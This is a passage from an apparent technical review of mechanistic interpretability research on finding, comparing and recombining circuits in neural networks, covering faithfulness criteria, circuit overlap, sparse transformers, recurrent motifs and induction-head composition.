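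Lepori and colleagues objected that this work had not searched for single operations, such as a general "repeat". They looked for single operations in simpler tasks. In one, a network has to pick the odd one out of four images. Three show one shape inside and touching another, and the fourth breaks one of these two conditions. Lepori and colleagues trained one mask to detect "inside" and another to detect "touching", then checked whether each subnetwork could detect its own condition but not the other, and whether removing it damaged only that ability.

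The results mostly went in the expected direction, both in image networks and in a small language model that checked grammatical agreement. In networks that combined "touching" with counting shapes, however, the detector for "touching" was compact and removable, but counting was spread more widely. In three cases, the results did not differ significantly from those of a network with random weights. This comparison matters because the researchers chose their search settings to make the subnetworks look as separable as possible.

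The two studies are compatible, because a network can have a removable part for "inside" and still learn a second copy of a function when it needs that function elsewhere.

### Masks over connections, and three criteria

A weight mask picks out scattered weights, and it can be hard to tell from them which parts of the network pass information to which. For transformers, researchers more often draw a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with an edge wherever one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 such edges. ACDC removes edges one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output too much. Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients, or learn a mask over all the edges at once with an objective like the one above. Masks over activations work the same way, and Mondorf and colleagues used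 them to find circuits for string-editing operations.

Researchers judge the resulting circuit by three criteria. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every edge outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. A circuit is minimal if no part can be removed without loss. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, so that the model can no longer do the task without the circuit.

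Suppose that heads A and B each add 2 to the score of the right answer, and the wrong answer always scores 1:

| Heads left working | Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1 | right |
| A only | 2 | 1 | right |
| B only | 2 | 1 | right |
| neither | 0 | 1 | wrong |

Head A alone is a faithful circuit, because the model still answers correctly without head B, and it is also minimal. But it isn't complete, because the model also answers correctly without A. A and B together are complete but not minimal, so a network with redundant parts may have no circuit that meets all three criteria.

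Faithfulness also depends on the measure used. In the example, head A gives the same answer as the full model but only half the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines this kind of sensitivity in published measures.

### Pruning until the parts separate

To train a mask, one must already know which function to look for. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, instead let the functions emerge from the wiring:

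1. Train a network, delete the hidden units that seem to matter least to its error, and retrain. Repeat until accuracy no longer recovers, then go back one step.
2. Do the same with individual connections, deleting the smallest weights.
3. Within each layer, group the units that feed the same later units.
4. Merge groups in neighbouring layers if nearly all their connections are with each other.

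Patil and colleagues tested this method on logical functions built from known sub-functions. The more outputs used a sub-function, the more often the method recovered it. They suggest that when only a few outputs use a sub-function, computing it separately may not be efficient for the network. In a task with two handwritten digits side by side, the method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task that fed the digits into further logical functions, it usually found the output modules but seldom separated the middle layers.

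"Reuse" here means that several later parts of the network use the same result. It does not include applying the same operation to different inputs, as in the two sums. Patil and colleagues agree that a standard network has to learn the operation again for each set of inputs.

The method also changes the network it examines. Before pruning, networks with two or three hidden layers showed no clear separation, even for a task made of two unrelated halves. The modules may therefore reflect the structure of the task more than how an ordinary network solves it.

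### Training networks to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. They then used a mask to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, fixing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

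One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A feed-forward block in the first layer produces two signals at each token. One marks an opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the right token and copies the second to the end of the string. The head therefore receives only two signals from the block, which is the kind of narrow output a function call would require, but the experiment doesn't show whether the head would work if a different block produced the same signals.

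Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's small size, because it concerns the behaviour of an unpruned network.

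*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain unexplained.

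### Circuits that the search creates

The post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication with small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked understandable. The author then searched for a circuit that could not be a real part of the model, one that would follow a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" with "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

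Some nodes also changed their job. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

A further test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During the search the two people were always of opposite gender, so a circuit could choose the pronoun using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 runs of the search, 77 reached the required accuracy, but many of those produced a circuit that used only the second name and failed when the genders matched.

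This also weakens the conclusion from SCAN, because a mask trained on a narrow set of commands may keep a shortcut and drop a rule that the full network uses.

The post's author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues had already written that their ablation test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The post also cites earlier work that used masks to find capable subnetworks in networks with random weights. One commenter wasn't troubled by this, and compared such a subnetwork to a usable screw found by searching through enough scrap metal, whose shape is still a good clue to what it is for.

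The value that replaces the missing activations also affects the result. In the replication, using zeros usually gave smaller circuits than using averages, while a commenter had generally found the opposite. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC on GPT-2 with a fixed threshold. ACDC kept 353 edges on average when the removed edges carried values from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when they carried zeros.

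Scoring can also make a circuit seem more accurate than it is. Many studies keep all outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Several circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues set out to find circuits for the same task that had as little as possible in common. They found one circuit, then searched again with an added penalty for every edge already in use. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is *Mary*. Here are the two circuits they found in GPT-2:

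| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would be right 50 per cent of the time, so both circuits count as faithful and complete. They share only 96 edges, 4.1 per cent of the edges found in either circuit. Eight other tasks gave similar pairs of circuits, with overlaps of 5 to 11 per cent.

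Chen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Each edge adds a little to the final scores, and there are so many subsets of edges that some very different ones will add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer normally scores well above the others, these subsets will all produce it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many working mechanisms for a task, all active at the same time in normal use.

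The numbers in the table are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, but it does no better than guessing. So either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or B fails when the rest of the model is running. In either case, B can't independently take over from A. The experiment does show that neither circuit can be *the* mechanism for the task.

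Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 edges in common out of 7,382, but those 11 alone were more than 90 per cent accurate. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output, reached 86.7 per cent. Without these three edges, the search could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could when the researchers treated sentences with the two names in different orders as separate tasks. Whether a circuit has an indispensable core can thus depend on how broadly one defines the task.

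Bayat Makou and colleagues reply that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms. They used a simple copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and must continue with D. They ran ACDC separately on common and rare words in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and obtained 75 circuits. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most word groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models that used different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference.

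Repeated searches on the same kind of words also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running a search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select. This should remove edges that a single run selected by chance, but it can't remove errors common to every run.

### Decomposing the weights, and a stricter test

All these searches treat single heads, neurons or weights as the units, although one computation may be spread over several of them. A popular alternative is the transcoder, a simpler substitute trained to reproduce the output of a feed-forward block. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a substitute may reach the same output by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms produce the same list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in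 a small logical model that substitutes spanning several layers can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. This is a particular problem when looking for function calls, because the explanation then omits an intermediate call that the network makes.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the weights themselves. They write each weight matrix as

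W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Each piece u_c v_cᵀ measures how much of the direction v_c is present in its input and writes a proportional amount in the direction u_c. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then favours pieces that are seldom important, and few important pieces at any one token.

Braun and colleagues' main novelty is how they test the unimportant pieces. Suppose two parts of a network add 5 and −5 to a score. Removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary search can discard them and return a neat circuit, even though removing only one would change the score by 5. Braun and colleagues require the output to stay almost the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is wholly or partly removed. Since they can't try every combination, they test random ones and use an adversarial optimiser to look for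 the most damaging one.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were used, and on average 205 mattered at any one token. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number used hardly changed, which suggests that it reflects the model rather than the search settings. Many pieces have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions. Most pieces in the attention layers are spread over several heads, so a search that treats whole heads as units would miss them.

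But a piece is much smaller than a module. An antonym module might consist of dozens of pieces in several matrices. The researchers have a method for grouping pieces but rarely used it. The pieces also don't capture everything. With only the pieces rated above zero switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training.

The stricter test casts doubt on many published subnetworks, because most search methods remove everything outside the circuit at once or in random selections. A circuit that passes such a test may still depend on the discarded parts cancelling out. But an adversary may be too strict. A commenter on the replication post, who works with these decompositions, noted that an adversary can break even a faithful circuit by assembling random noise, and recommended making it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs. Braun and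 colleagues' decomposition holds up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search but breaks down completely by 160. They argue that complete robustness would not be desirable anyway, which leaves open how strong an adversary a genuine module should survive.

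## Checking whether modules are reused and can be recombined

If a trained network reuses its modules as a program reuses its functions, different tasks that need the same step should use the same components. Parts found in separate searches should also keep working when an experimenter combines them. Researchers have tested both predictions, but a network with no function calls can sometimes pass either test.

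### Ten operations on strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared circuits for ten closely related operations inside one network. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights on about 83,000 examples of the operations and their combinations. Each input names an operation and gives it something to work on. Six of the operations take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
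|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations take two strings and either join them, in one order or the other, or delete one. The trained model was between 83 and 100 per cent accurate, depending on the operation.

For each operation, the researchers trained a mask over the model's neurons and fixed every neuron outside the mask at its average value on that operation's examples. They then measured how much the resulting circuits overlap. For two circuits A and B, treated as sets of neurons, the measures are

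IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoM = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the share of neurons in either circuit that belong to both. Intersection over minimum (IoM) is the share of the smaller circuit's neurons that also belong to the larger one. Suppose circuit A has 100 neurons, circuit B has 200, and they share 60. Together they contain 240 distinct neurons, so IoU is 60/240 = 0.25, while IoM is 60/100 = 0.60. IoU can therefore be low even when most of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

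Random circuits also overlap. If A and B were picked at random from a network of 1,000 neurons, they would share about 100 × 200 / 1,000 = 20 neurons, which gives an IoU of 0.07 and an IoM of 0.20. This chance overlap rises with circuit size, so a raw overlap figure means little unless it is compared with chance. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared 19,900 pairs of circuits that recall individual facts in GPT-2 Large with random sets of the same sizes, and found that the real circuits overlapped substantially more.

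Most pairs of circuits in the string model had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, which is well above chance for small circuits. But the largest circuit, for joining two strings in reverse order, kept 39 per cent of the neurons, and two random circuits of that size would have an IoU of 0.24. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and IoMs of about 0.60. Yet these three did worse on each other's operations than many pairs that overlapped less.

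The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, with the repeat circuit reaching 90 per cent accuracy, but the copy circuit could not perform those tasks. One would expect this if the larger circuits used copying as a step.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that a circuit can look far more versatile than it is. They scored each circuit by how closely its predictions matched the full model's, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task. But swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so copying A B C D E still gets three of the five symbols right. At the positions where copying and swapping give different symbols, the copy circuit scored 0.01.

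### Attention heads that two tasks share

Operations on strings resemble each other by design, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reuse in GPT-2 Medium between two tasks that look quite different. One task is to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The other is to name the colour of one object from a list of three coloured objects.

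In the name task, some heads detect that *John* occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer mover heads away from *John*, so the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the colour task, heads again detect a repeated word, the object in the question, and mover heads again copy the answer. But other heads, which the paper calls content gatherers, steer the mover heads towards the answer instead of away from a wrong one. Of the 32 heads that matter most for either task, 25 matter for both.

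The circuits for two further tasks, naming a country's capital and completing a range of years with a later year, shared only 17 to 25 per cent of their components with the circuits for the first two tasks. The 78 per cent overlap between those first two circuits is therefore not just what any two circuits in GPT-2 Medium would share.

Merullo and colleagues then used what they knew about names to improve the model's performance on colours, where its accuracy was only 49.6 per cent. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task but spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. They forced three of these heads, and a fourth head that directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes.

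The new accuracy does not measure the model's own ability, because the experimenters had in effect specified which answers to rule out. The mover heads provide better evidence of reuse. The experimenters did not edit these heads, but the heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. They apparently respond to the inhibition signal in the same way whether the words are names or colours, as a reusable part should.

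This kind of overlap shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, at least five of XL's top heads for the names task did the same kind of job in the colours task. A larger model may use the same method for two tasks but rely on different heads.

High overlap is also ambiguous, because a shared component may be important for every task rather than for those tasks in particular. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, on five models with two to four billion weights. When they built circuits out of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits for different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing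 another task's circuit did. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons reduced performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. But the neurons in a circuit mostly changed from one example to the next. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89 per cent when circuits were made of whole components. Whether a study finds reuse can therefore depend on whether it examines neurons or whole components.

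The choice of search method can also change the measured overlap. When Li and Subramani used two standard methods to find circuits for the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23. That is less than half the overlap they found between circuits for different tasks when they used a single method. IoUs are therefore hard to compare across papers.

Overlap also turns out to be a weak guide to whether one circuit can stand in for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 136 comparisons between versions of the same task, such as name sentences with two people and with three. They found a circuit for each version and tried it on the other:

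| Does each circuit work on the other version? | Pairs | Median IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Both do | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

Pairs that worked in both directions overlapped no more than pairs that worked in only one.

### Merging two masks

To test recombination, Mondorf and colleagues switched on two circuits at once. The union of two masks keeps every neuron that belongs to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can solve echo, but their union solved it 78 per cent of the time. Other unions also gained abilities, though usually at a cost. These are the accuracies for swap and repeat:

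| Operation tested | Swap circuit | Repeat circuit | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap | 94% | 21% | 84% |
| repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% |
| shift | 7% | 1% | 31% |

The union of the two circuits reversed strings twice as often as the swap circuit alone, but it could no longer repeat strings at all. If the circuits were independent functions, combining them should not stop either one from working.

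The echo result cannot be explained by the network combining repeat with reverse. Repeating doubles the length of a string and reversing leaves it unchanged, so no sequence of the two can turn A B C D into the five symbols A B C D D. Applying each operation once to A B C D, in either order, gives D C B A D C B A.

Merging two circuits' masks is different from applying one function to another's output. The union runs the neurons of both circuits in a single pass over the original input, and nothing ensures that one circuit's output becomes the other's input. The circuits may also interact in ways that don't occur when each runs alone.

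A more ordinary explanation is that the full model can already perform echo with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and a union turns more of that model back on, possibly including enough of the neurons used for echo. A union that covered the whole network would perform all ten operations, whatever the network's internal organisation. One could test this explanation by adding random neurons to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that the added neurons shift the activations towards a state from which the model can perform another of its operations.

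The order of the circuits also matters. Neurons outside the union stay fixed at their averages for the first circuit's task, so "repeat with reverse" and "reverse with repeat" are different networks. Those averages may carry some information about the task, in addition to what the selected neurons contribute.

One circuit can also contain two mechanisms without combining them. Rai and colleagues used a standard method to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B from an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found from only one task scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.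 The mixed circuit did well on both tasks mainly because it contained a mechanism for each.

### Thirty-nine speech-sound circuits

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) made the most ambitious attempt so far to assemble circuits, in *CircuitTree*. They started from HuBERT, a speech transformer, and recordings of 20 people pronouncing syllables made of one consonant and one vowel. For each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants, they searched for a circuit that detects whether the sound occurs in a syllable. Their search method, from *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), prunes weights and connections together.

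When Wei and colleagues merged pairs of vowel circuits by plain union, the merged circuits were much worse at telling the vowels apart than the two circuits run separately. They give two reasons. First, some circuits keep 2 to 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the union behaves like the denser circuit. Second, a weight that one circuit depends on may harm another.

They correct for density by rescaling. If circuit i keeps a fraction d_i of a given matrix, its scale factor for that matrix is

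σ_i = t / d_i, where t = (d_1 × d_2 × … × d_N)^(1/N)

and N is the number of circuits. For two circuits that keep 2 and 18 per cent, t is √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06. The sparse circuit's factor is therefore 3 and the dense circuit's is 1/3. The method limits all factors to between 0.05 and 5.

To deal with interference, it merges only where merging does little harm:

1. Take the model's matrices one at a time, from input to output.
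2. Provisionally replace the circuits' separate masks for that matrix with their union.
3. Test every circuit again. Keep the shared mask if each circuit's F1 score, which penalises both missed sounds and false alarms, stays within 0.02 of what it was before merging. Otherwise go back to separate masks for that matrix.

With many circuits, the order of merging matters. Adding 16 circuits one by one takes 135 tests per matrix, because adding each circuit means testing all the earlier ones again. Merging them into pairs, then fours, then eights takes 64. The tree in the method's name records what each group shares, so a failed merge doesn't undo earlier successful ones. On the 15 vowels, separate circuits were 82.3 per cent accurate, circuits merged one by one 77.9 per cent, and circuits merged in balanced groups 81.8 per cent. The full HuBERT model reached 86.4 per cent.

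For complete syllables, the merged circuits got 64.8 per cent right, against 66.0 per cent for the 39 circuits run separately. Wei and colleagues report that 99.5 per cent of the matrices are shared, but this includes matrices shared by only some of the sounds, and only 30.3 per cent are shared by all of them. Each sound also keeps its own set of shared and private masks, so the result is closer to 39 overlapping networks than to one network with 39 functions.

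The researchers designed the level above the sound detectors. A separate circuit, the gate, detects whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The system then sends the recording to the vowel and consonant detectors and puts their outputs into a template with two slots. The gate is itself a pruned part of HuBERT, but the researchers chose what it should detect and what the system does with the result. Every detector takes the recording as its input, and none uses another's output. The experiment is good evidence that many circuits can share most of their matrices with little loss in performance. But the researchers wrote every call in the system, so the experiment doesn't show whether HuBERT makes calls of its own.

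### Reuse over time in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks offer a different kind of reuse, because they apply the same weights at every moment. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience. A typical one shows a direction on a circle, hides it, and after a delay asks for the same direction or the opposite one. An extra input, the rule, tells the network which task it is doing. Leaving out noise, the network's state h changes according to

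τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

where u is the input, including the rule, W_rec and W_in are learned weights, b is a learned constant, τ sets the speed, and σ is a function that keeps activity positive. With a constant input, the state tends to settle at certain points and stay there. When a task requires remembering a direction, these points form a ring, and the position on the ring stores the angle.

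Driscoll and colleagues call such patterns dynamical motifs. To test whether two tasks share one, they gradually changed the rule input from one task to the other and followed the resting points. For the "same direction" and "opposite direction" memory tasks, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, so both tasks use the same memory. For other pairs of tasks, the relevant resting point jumped. A jump is weaker evidence about sharing than a smooth change, because another route between the two rules might have been smooth. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, which suggests that a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing.

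Silencing groups of neurons gave matching results. Silencing a group that was active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. This experiment depends on motifs lining up with individual neurons, which they did only in networks whose activity could not go below zero. The other networks also had motifs, but these were spread across neurons, so a search for groups of neurons would have missed them.

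The paper also directly tests whether modules can be recombined. The researchers trained a network on two tasks: responding in the opposite direction without a memory delay, and remembering a direction without reversing it. They then froze all the weights and trained only a new rule input, one number per neuron, for a task that required both remembering and reversing. The network learned this task about as fast as one that had trained on all 14 other tasks. A network that had never learned to reverse was slower, and eventually formed a new motif for reversing while still using its old memory ring.

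That last case shows that a new rule input can create a motif as well as select one, so success on the new task does not by itself prove reuse. The speed of learning and the matching resting points are stronger evidence of reuse. The motifs also act in order, unlike masks combined in a union. The reversing motif moves the state to a new position and the memory ring then holds it there, so the second motif works on the result of the first, much as g works on f(x) in g(f(x)).

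However, one motif passes the network's entire state to the next, with no narrow interface between them. The network switches motifs when the experimenters change the input, for example by removing the stimulus, so something outside the network controls when each part operates, as in the syllable system. Driscoll and colleagues leave open how a network recruits motifs in sequence.

Motifs can also behave differently together than they do apart. *Algebraic Emergence of Effective Theories in Canonical Recurrent Motifs* (Dehghani, 2026) models two patterns from brain circuits as small machines with a few states each. One adjusts the overall strength of a signal, and the other picks a winner between two competing groups of neurons. When the winner sets the adjustment, repeating a particular pair of inputs makes the combined machine alternate between two states, with both parts changing together.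 No single input could produce this cycle, and it doesn't exist when the two machines run side by side unconnected. These are hand-built models, not trained networks, but they illustrate why a complete description of two modules may not predict what they do once connected.

### From overlap to calls

IoU and IoM can't show whether a repeat module uses a copy module or the reverse, because they give the same number whichever circuit comes first. Containment is a slightly better clue. If a task consists of f followed by g, and the network has only one part for f, the circuit for the whole task should contain the circuit for f. The copy circuit fits this pattern because it lies inside the others. But it would also lie inside them if all the operations needed the same connections to carry symbols from input to output, and no part ever received a finished copy to work on.

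Low overlap doesn't rule out one module calling another either. A module that finds antonyms and a module that translates them could share no neurons, even though the second depends entirely on the first. Low overlap between two circuits also doesn't show that they do different things, since Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the same task that shared very few edges.

Overlap between circuits is most useful for narrowing the search for reused modules. If two circuits overlap much more than random circuits of the same size do, and much more than either overlaps with the circuits for unrelated tasks, the common part is a good candidate. To test whether other parts of the network use it, researchers need to change its output and check whether the parts that should respond do so, as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads.

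## Tracing one module's output into another

A feed-forward block can read an earlier module's result from the residual stream only as input to its neurons. An attention head can read it in three ways, and the way it does so determines whether the earlier module changes what the head copies or where it copies from.

### How one head feeds another

At each position i, an attention head computes three short vectors from the residual stream x_i: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. It scores each position j, up to and including i, by multiplying the query at i with the key at j. It then turns the scores into weights A_ij that sum to 1, with each weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j), leaving out a scaling constant. Finally, it adds this to the stream at position i:

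W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its values determine what it takes. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, depending on whether an earlier head's output enters a later head's queries, keys or values. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one larger head, because together they still only move information. Q- and K-composition let one head's output change where another head attends, which no single head can do.

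One can estimate from the weights alone how strongly two heads are linked. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV = W_O W_V belongs to the earlier head, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the later one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction in which the earlier head writes. Elhage and colleagues calculated such scores for a two-layer model without feed-forward blocks and subtracted what random matrices would give. Most heads showed no substantial composition. The exception was K-composition between one head in the first layer and a few in the second. A software bug had introduced an error into their published chart of these scores, so the heads' behaviour is better evidence than the chart.

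### An induction head on four tokens

The linked heads in the second layer are induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. For example, the model should continue the sequence *red fox ran red* with *fox*.

The head in the first layer attends to the previous token. At each position, it writes the identity of the token before. The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from this note, not from the token at the position itself. At the last position its query stands for *red*, so it looks for a position whose note says *red*. If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the result is as follows:

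| Position | Token | Note from the first layer | Score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | fox | red | 4 | 95% |
| 3 | ran | fox | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | red | ran | 0 | 2% |

The value at position 2 still represents the token there, so the induction head copies *fox* and raises its score as the next word. Without the notes, the head could not find position 2.

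Elhage and colleagues tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary statistics about which words follow which were useless there. The earlier head only has to pass the later one the identity of the previous token. But the behaviour alone doesn't establish this mechanism, because a second algorithm can produce the same result in models whose residual stream carries information about position.

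### A variable lookup that feeds an adder

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on a task that needs a similar lookup followed by a calculation. An input such as *b* = 17, *a* = 42, *b* + 19 assigns numbers to variables and ends with a sum to compute modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and its only feed-forward block is in the second layer.

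The researchers held out about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form, so if they held out 1 + 3, they also held out *c* + 3 with *c* = 1. They also kept certain variables out of the first or last place in the sum. The trained network correctly answered 99.4 per cent of sums with new pairs and 99.6 per cent of sums with variables in new places.

For *b* + 19, it works like this:

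1. In the first layer, the head at 17 attends to the token just before it and writes the label *b* at 17's position.
2. In the same layer, the head at the final equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and copies their labels there.
3. In the second layer, the label *b* in the query at the equals sign matches the label *b* in the key at 17. The head attends to 17 and to 19, and copies both numbers to the equals sign.
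4. The feed-forward block there adds the two numbers and the network outputs 36.

Steps 1 to 3 are an induction head, except that the first layer supplies a label to the query as well as the key, so the lookup uses both Q- and K-composition.

The block adds using waves, as networks in earlier studies of modular addition did. For numbers n and m, a neuron's input closely matches

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

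where the whole number k sets the neuron's frequency, and α and β are offsets. The next weights combine the neurons so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer.

This block received almost the same vector whether the sum contained numbers or variables that stood for them. Exoo and colleagues then tested the adder on its own. They passed two numbers' original vectors through the second head's value and output matrices, added the results, and fed the total into the feed-forward block. The adder got all but two of the 3,481 possible pairs right, or 99.94 per cent. This test involved no variable lookup, so the adder doesn't need any by-product of the lookup. The numbers were still in the network's own encoding, though, so the test doesn't show whether the adder could handle any other.

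Csordás and colleagues had found networks that learned addition twice, and suggested that the networks had difficulty bringing different inputs to one adder in the same format. Here the second attention head solves that problem by applying the same matrices to every number it copies. It also helped that the researchers left out the first layer's feed-forward block, because the network then couldn't add the numbers until they reached the second layer.

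The adder and the lookup formed at different times. In the first 5,000 training steps, the network learned to add numbers given directly, and only traces of the lookup appeared. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the labels in the second layer began to match properly, and accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply. Sums with *b* in a position where it never appeared during training still failed. The fault was in the lookup rather than the adder. The equals sign attended too weakly to *b* in the first layer, so the second layer didn't fetch its number. The problem disappeared between steps 14,500 and 16,000. In a second training run, the same late problem affected *k* instead.

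The network also had to be trained on at least a quarter of the pairs of numbers to generalise to the rest, and sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common in the training data as sums of two plain numbers.

Exoo and colleagues also proved, for a simplified network, why an existing adder would attract a lookup. Let W be the matrix that scores a key against a query, ℓ_v the label of variable v as the first layer writes it, and p a marker for the final position. If the adder and the first layer already work, one step of training on sums with one variable changes W mainly by adding

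Σ_v ℓ_v (ℓ_v + p)ᵀ

Suppose the labels and p are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. With ℓ_b + p as the query, the number assigned to *b* gets a score of 2, a number assigned to any other variable gets 1, and padding gets 0. The adder produces the right sum only if it receives the right number, so the error signal passing back through the adder favours that number's position, and training moves the query toward ℓ_b + p.

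The theorem requires many more numbers and positions than variables. The trained network had 59 numbers but only 16 positions for 12 variables, so the proof explains the network's behavior more by analogy than by derivation.

### Two pathways that meet in one head

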